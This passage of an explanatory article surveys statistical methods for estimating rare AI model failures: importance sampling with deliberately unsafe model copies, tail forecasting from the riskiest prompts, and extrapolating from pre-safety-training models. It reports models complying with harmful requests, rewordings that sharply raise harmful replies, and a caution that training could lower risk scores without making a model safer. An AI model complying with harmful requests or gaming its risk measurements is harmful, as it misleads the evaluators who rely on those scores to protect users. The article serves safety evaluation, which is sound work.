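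A larger sample can save money overall, because reviewers who wait for the last of 14 relevant documents in the sample to turn up may have to read nearly the whole collection. In one simulated review, the worst of 100 runs cost 14 times as much when the sample held 14 relevant documents as when it held 30. Courts have also sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets.

Even a large random sample can give an imprecise estimate of recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of grossly exaggerating the accuracy of recall estimates by quoting a margin of error that doesn't apply to recall. For example, a random sample of 2,400 documents can be used to estimate any share of the collection to within 2 percentage points. But if 1% of documents are relevant, the sample contains only about 24 relevant ones, so the margin of error on a recall of 80% is about 16 points.

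This makes the method much less practical for rare failures. If one document in ten is relevant, finding 14 relevant documents takes about 140 random labels. If the chatbot fails in one conversation in 2,500, finding 14 failures takes about 35,000 labels.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

An evaluator who can run the model isn't limited to a log of past conversations. Importance sampling, which earlier gave some logged answers a higher chance of selection, can also use a new distribution in which failures are common. If case x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the new distribution, the estimate from n cases is

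θ̂ = (1/n) × (sum over the failures found of p(x)/q(x))

In an early example from DeepMind, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to train a failure predictor on those falls. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on data from earlier in training, when failures were more common. They then favoured starting conditions in proportion to the square root of the predicted chance of failure. The table gives the number of attempts each method needed, and the figures for finding a failure are medians.

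| Task | Finding one failure: random | Finding one failure: guided | Estimating the rate: random | Estimating the rate: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Guidance cut the number of attempts needed to find a failure by a much larger factor than the number needed to estimate the rate, because a search can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. The method relies on the finished agent failing in the same situations as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure in some situations, a limited sample will often underestimate the risk.

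Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to small language models. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose one particular token next, an event with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the token, gave the best estimates. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero.

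A chatbot can also fail on an ordinary prompt by chance, because its replies vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token. When it instead answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

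To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled replies from the copy and weighted each one by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. If experts had to label the replies, they would need 10 to 20 times fewer labels too. The researchers used an AI judge instead, which is risky for rare failures. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in 100,000, false alarms can outnumber real failures.

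An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar prompt. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

### How importance sampling fails without warning

Even an unbiased estimate can be badly wrong in a single run, as with the heavily weighted easy answers earlier. Suppose the chatbot reveals an address once in 100,000 replies because a customer claims to be a relative, and equally often because it pastes in the wrong order record. An altered copy makes the first mistake 10% of the time, but the second only once in a million replies.

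A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy will contain about 100 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.0001, which gives an estimate of one in 100,000, half the true rate. The usual standard error is only about 10% of the estimate, because it is based on 100 similar failures, so the result looks precise. In about one run in 1,000, a wrong order record appears with a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to 1%, which is 500 times too high. These rare runs make the estimate correct on average, but almost every run gives about half the true rate.

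Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. During training they monitor the effective sample size, which falls when a few importance weights dominate. Monitoring it helps with unstable weights, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that never appears in the sample.

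The tests covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed only 128 samples per estimate after training, and 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check whether an update has halved the failure rate. The models tested were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

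Evaluators can look for gaps by building a second altered copy in a different way. If it produces other kinds of failure or a very different estimate, at least one of the copies is missing some failures. Evaluators can also calculate p(x)/q(x) for a real failure, such as one from a customer complaint. A very large ratio means the altered copy rarely produces that failure.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered copy, and periodically shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. They choose these replies using signals inside the model, so a kind of failure that gives no early signal would still get little of the sampling effort.

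### Estimating failures nobody has found

Importance sampling can estimate how often a model fails only if it finds some failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need to find any, because there are too many possible inputs to search for every catastrophic one. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if you treat the outputs as random.

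One method for estimating how often a model produces a rare output splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every other sample, so 65,000 real samples give over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial samples that would produce the rare output.

This method assumes that the two parts are independent. As an analogy, suppose a failure requires both an angry customer and a refund above $500, and each occurs in one conversation in 1,000. If they are independent, both occur in one conversation in a million. If angry customers are ten times as likely as others to want a large refund, the true rate is about one in 100,000. In tests, the method beat naive sampling but did worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found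 that for rare events, dependence between the parts mainly caused overestimates. Evaluators can test the assumption on events common enough to count, but it may still be false for rarer ones.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one. A prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test prompt has produced a failure, some come closer than others, and the closest ones indicate what to expect from a larger set. The method converts each probability to a score:

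ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%.

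Jones and colleagues tested forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts for sets of up to 90,000 prompts, and up to 500,000 for one measure of total risk. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific sentence of dangerous instructions, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities without labelling any replies. An ordinary failure can take many forms, so estimating its probability for each prompt would require many labelled replies or a method like that of Angell and colleagues.

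For the riskiest prompt in the larger set, 72% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

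Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that these forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the observed scores and that the test set contains the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be riskiest. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of an offensive first word for all 11 models they tested. In one example with a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues used a model to generate all the prompts for each substance from one instruction, which probably made their test sets more representative than a sample of real users' prompts.

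Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but under easy conditions. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the rest. Nearly every request therefore had rewordings in both parts, and the forecast covered only a little over twice as many prompts as it was based on.

An evaluator can fit the line to part of the test set and see whether the highest scores in the rest lie above it. This check can reveal a bend in the line, but not a type of prompt that is missing from the test set. If one prompt in 10,000 is a new type of attack, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real conversations will include about ten.

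Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make its risks easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They caution that training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so evaluators should check the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

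Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate from a version of the model that fails often. They need access to the model before and after safety training, and use the difference between the two to make mixtures:

ln p_α = ln p_before + α × (ln p_before − ln p_after) + constant

where each p is the probability of the next token. Setting α to −1 gives the model after safety training and 0 gives the model before it. Positive values go further in the unsafe direction.

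In their main example, a version of Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, or 12%. The estimate for any other value is

rate at α = (rate at 4.5) × e^(s(α − 4.5))

The slope, s, is the average rate at which the log probability of each observed failure rises with α. It can be computed from the models' token probabilities, so one batch of labels is enough to estimate both the failure rate and the slope. For example, if each step down in α divides the failure rate by six, the estimated rate for the safety-trained model, 5.5 steps down, is about six in a million. If the true factor is five, the rate is nearly three times as high.

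In 37 of 41 tests, extrapolation gave an estimate within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. It used up to about 1,000 labelled attempts for rates as low as one in 100,000, where direct sampling can require hundreds of thousands. Importance sampling, which reweights the same failures, was more accurate for short expressions, where failures took only one form. For longer functions, where failures took several forms, extrapolation avoided some of importance sampling's large errors.

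Extrapolation can also miss a form of failure. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post about a similar method, imagines a model that sometimes calls users "buffoon" and, much more rarely, "numbskull". If the less safe version is more likely to say "numbskull" but not "buffoon", the extrapolation tracks only "numbskull" and gives a failure rate of one in a million, however often the original model says "buffoon".

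An evaluator can test the slope by counting failures at a lower value of α. With a factor of six per step, the predicted rate at α = 2 is about 0.14%, so 5,000 labels should include about seven failures. That count would show a bend in the line, but it could easily miss "buffoon", because "numbskull" might still be far more common at α = 2 even if it is the rarer of the two in the model customers use.
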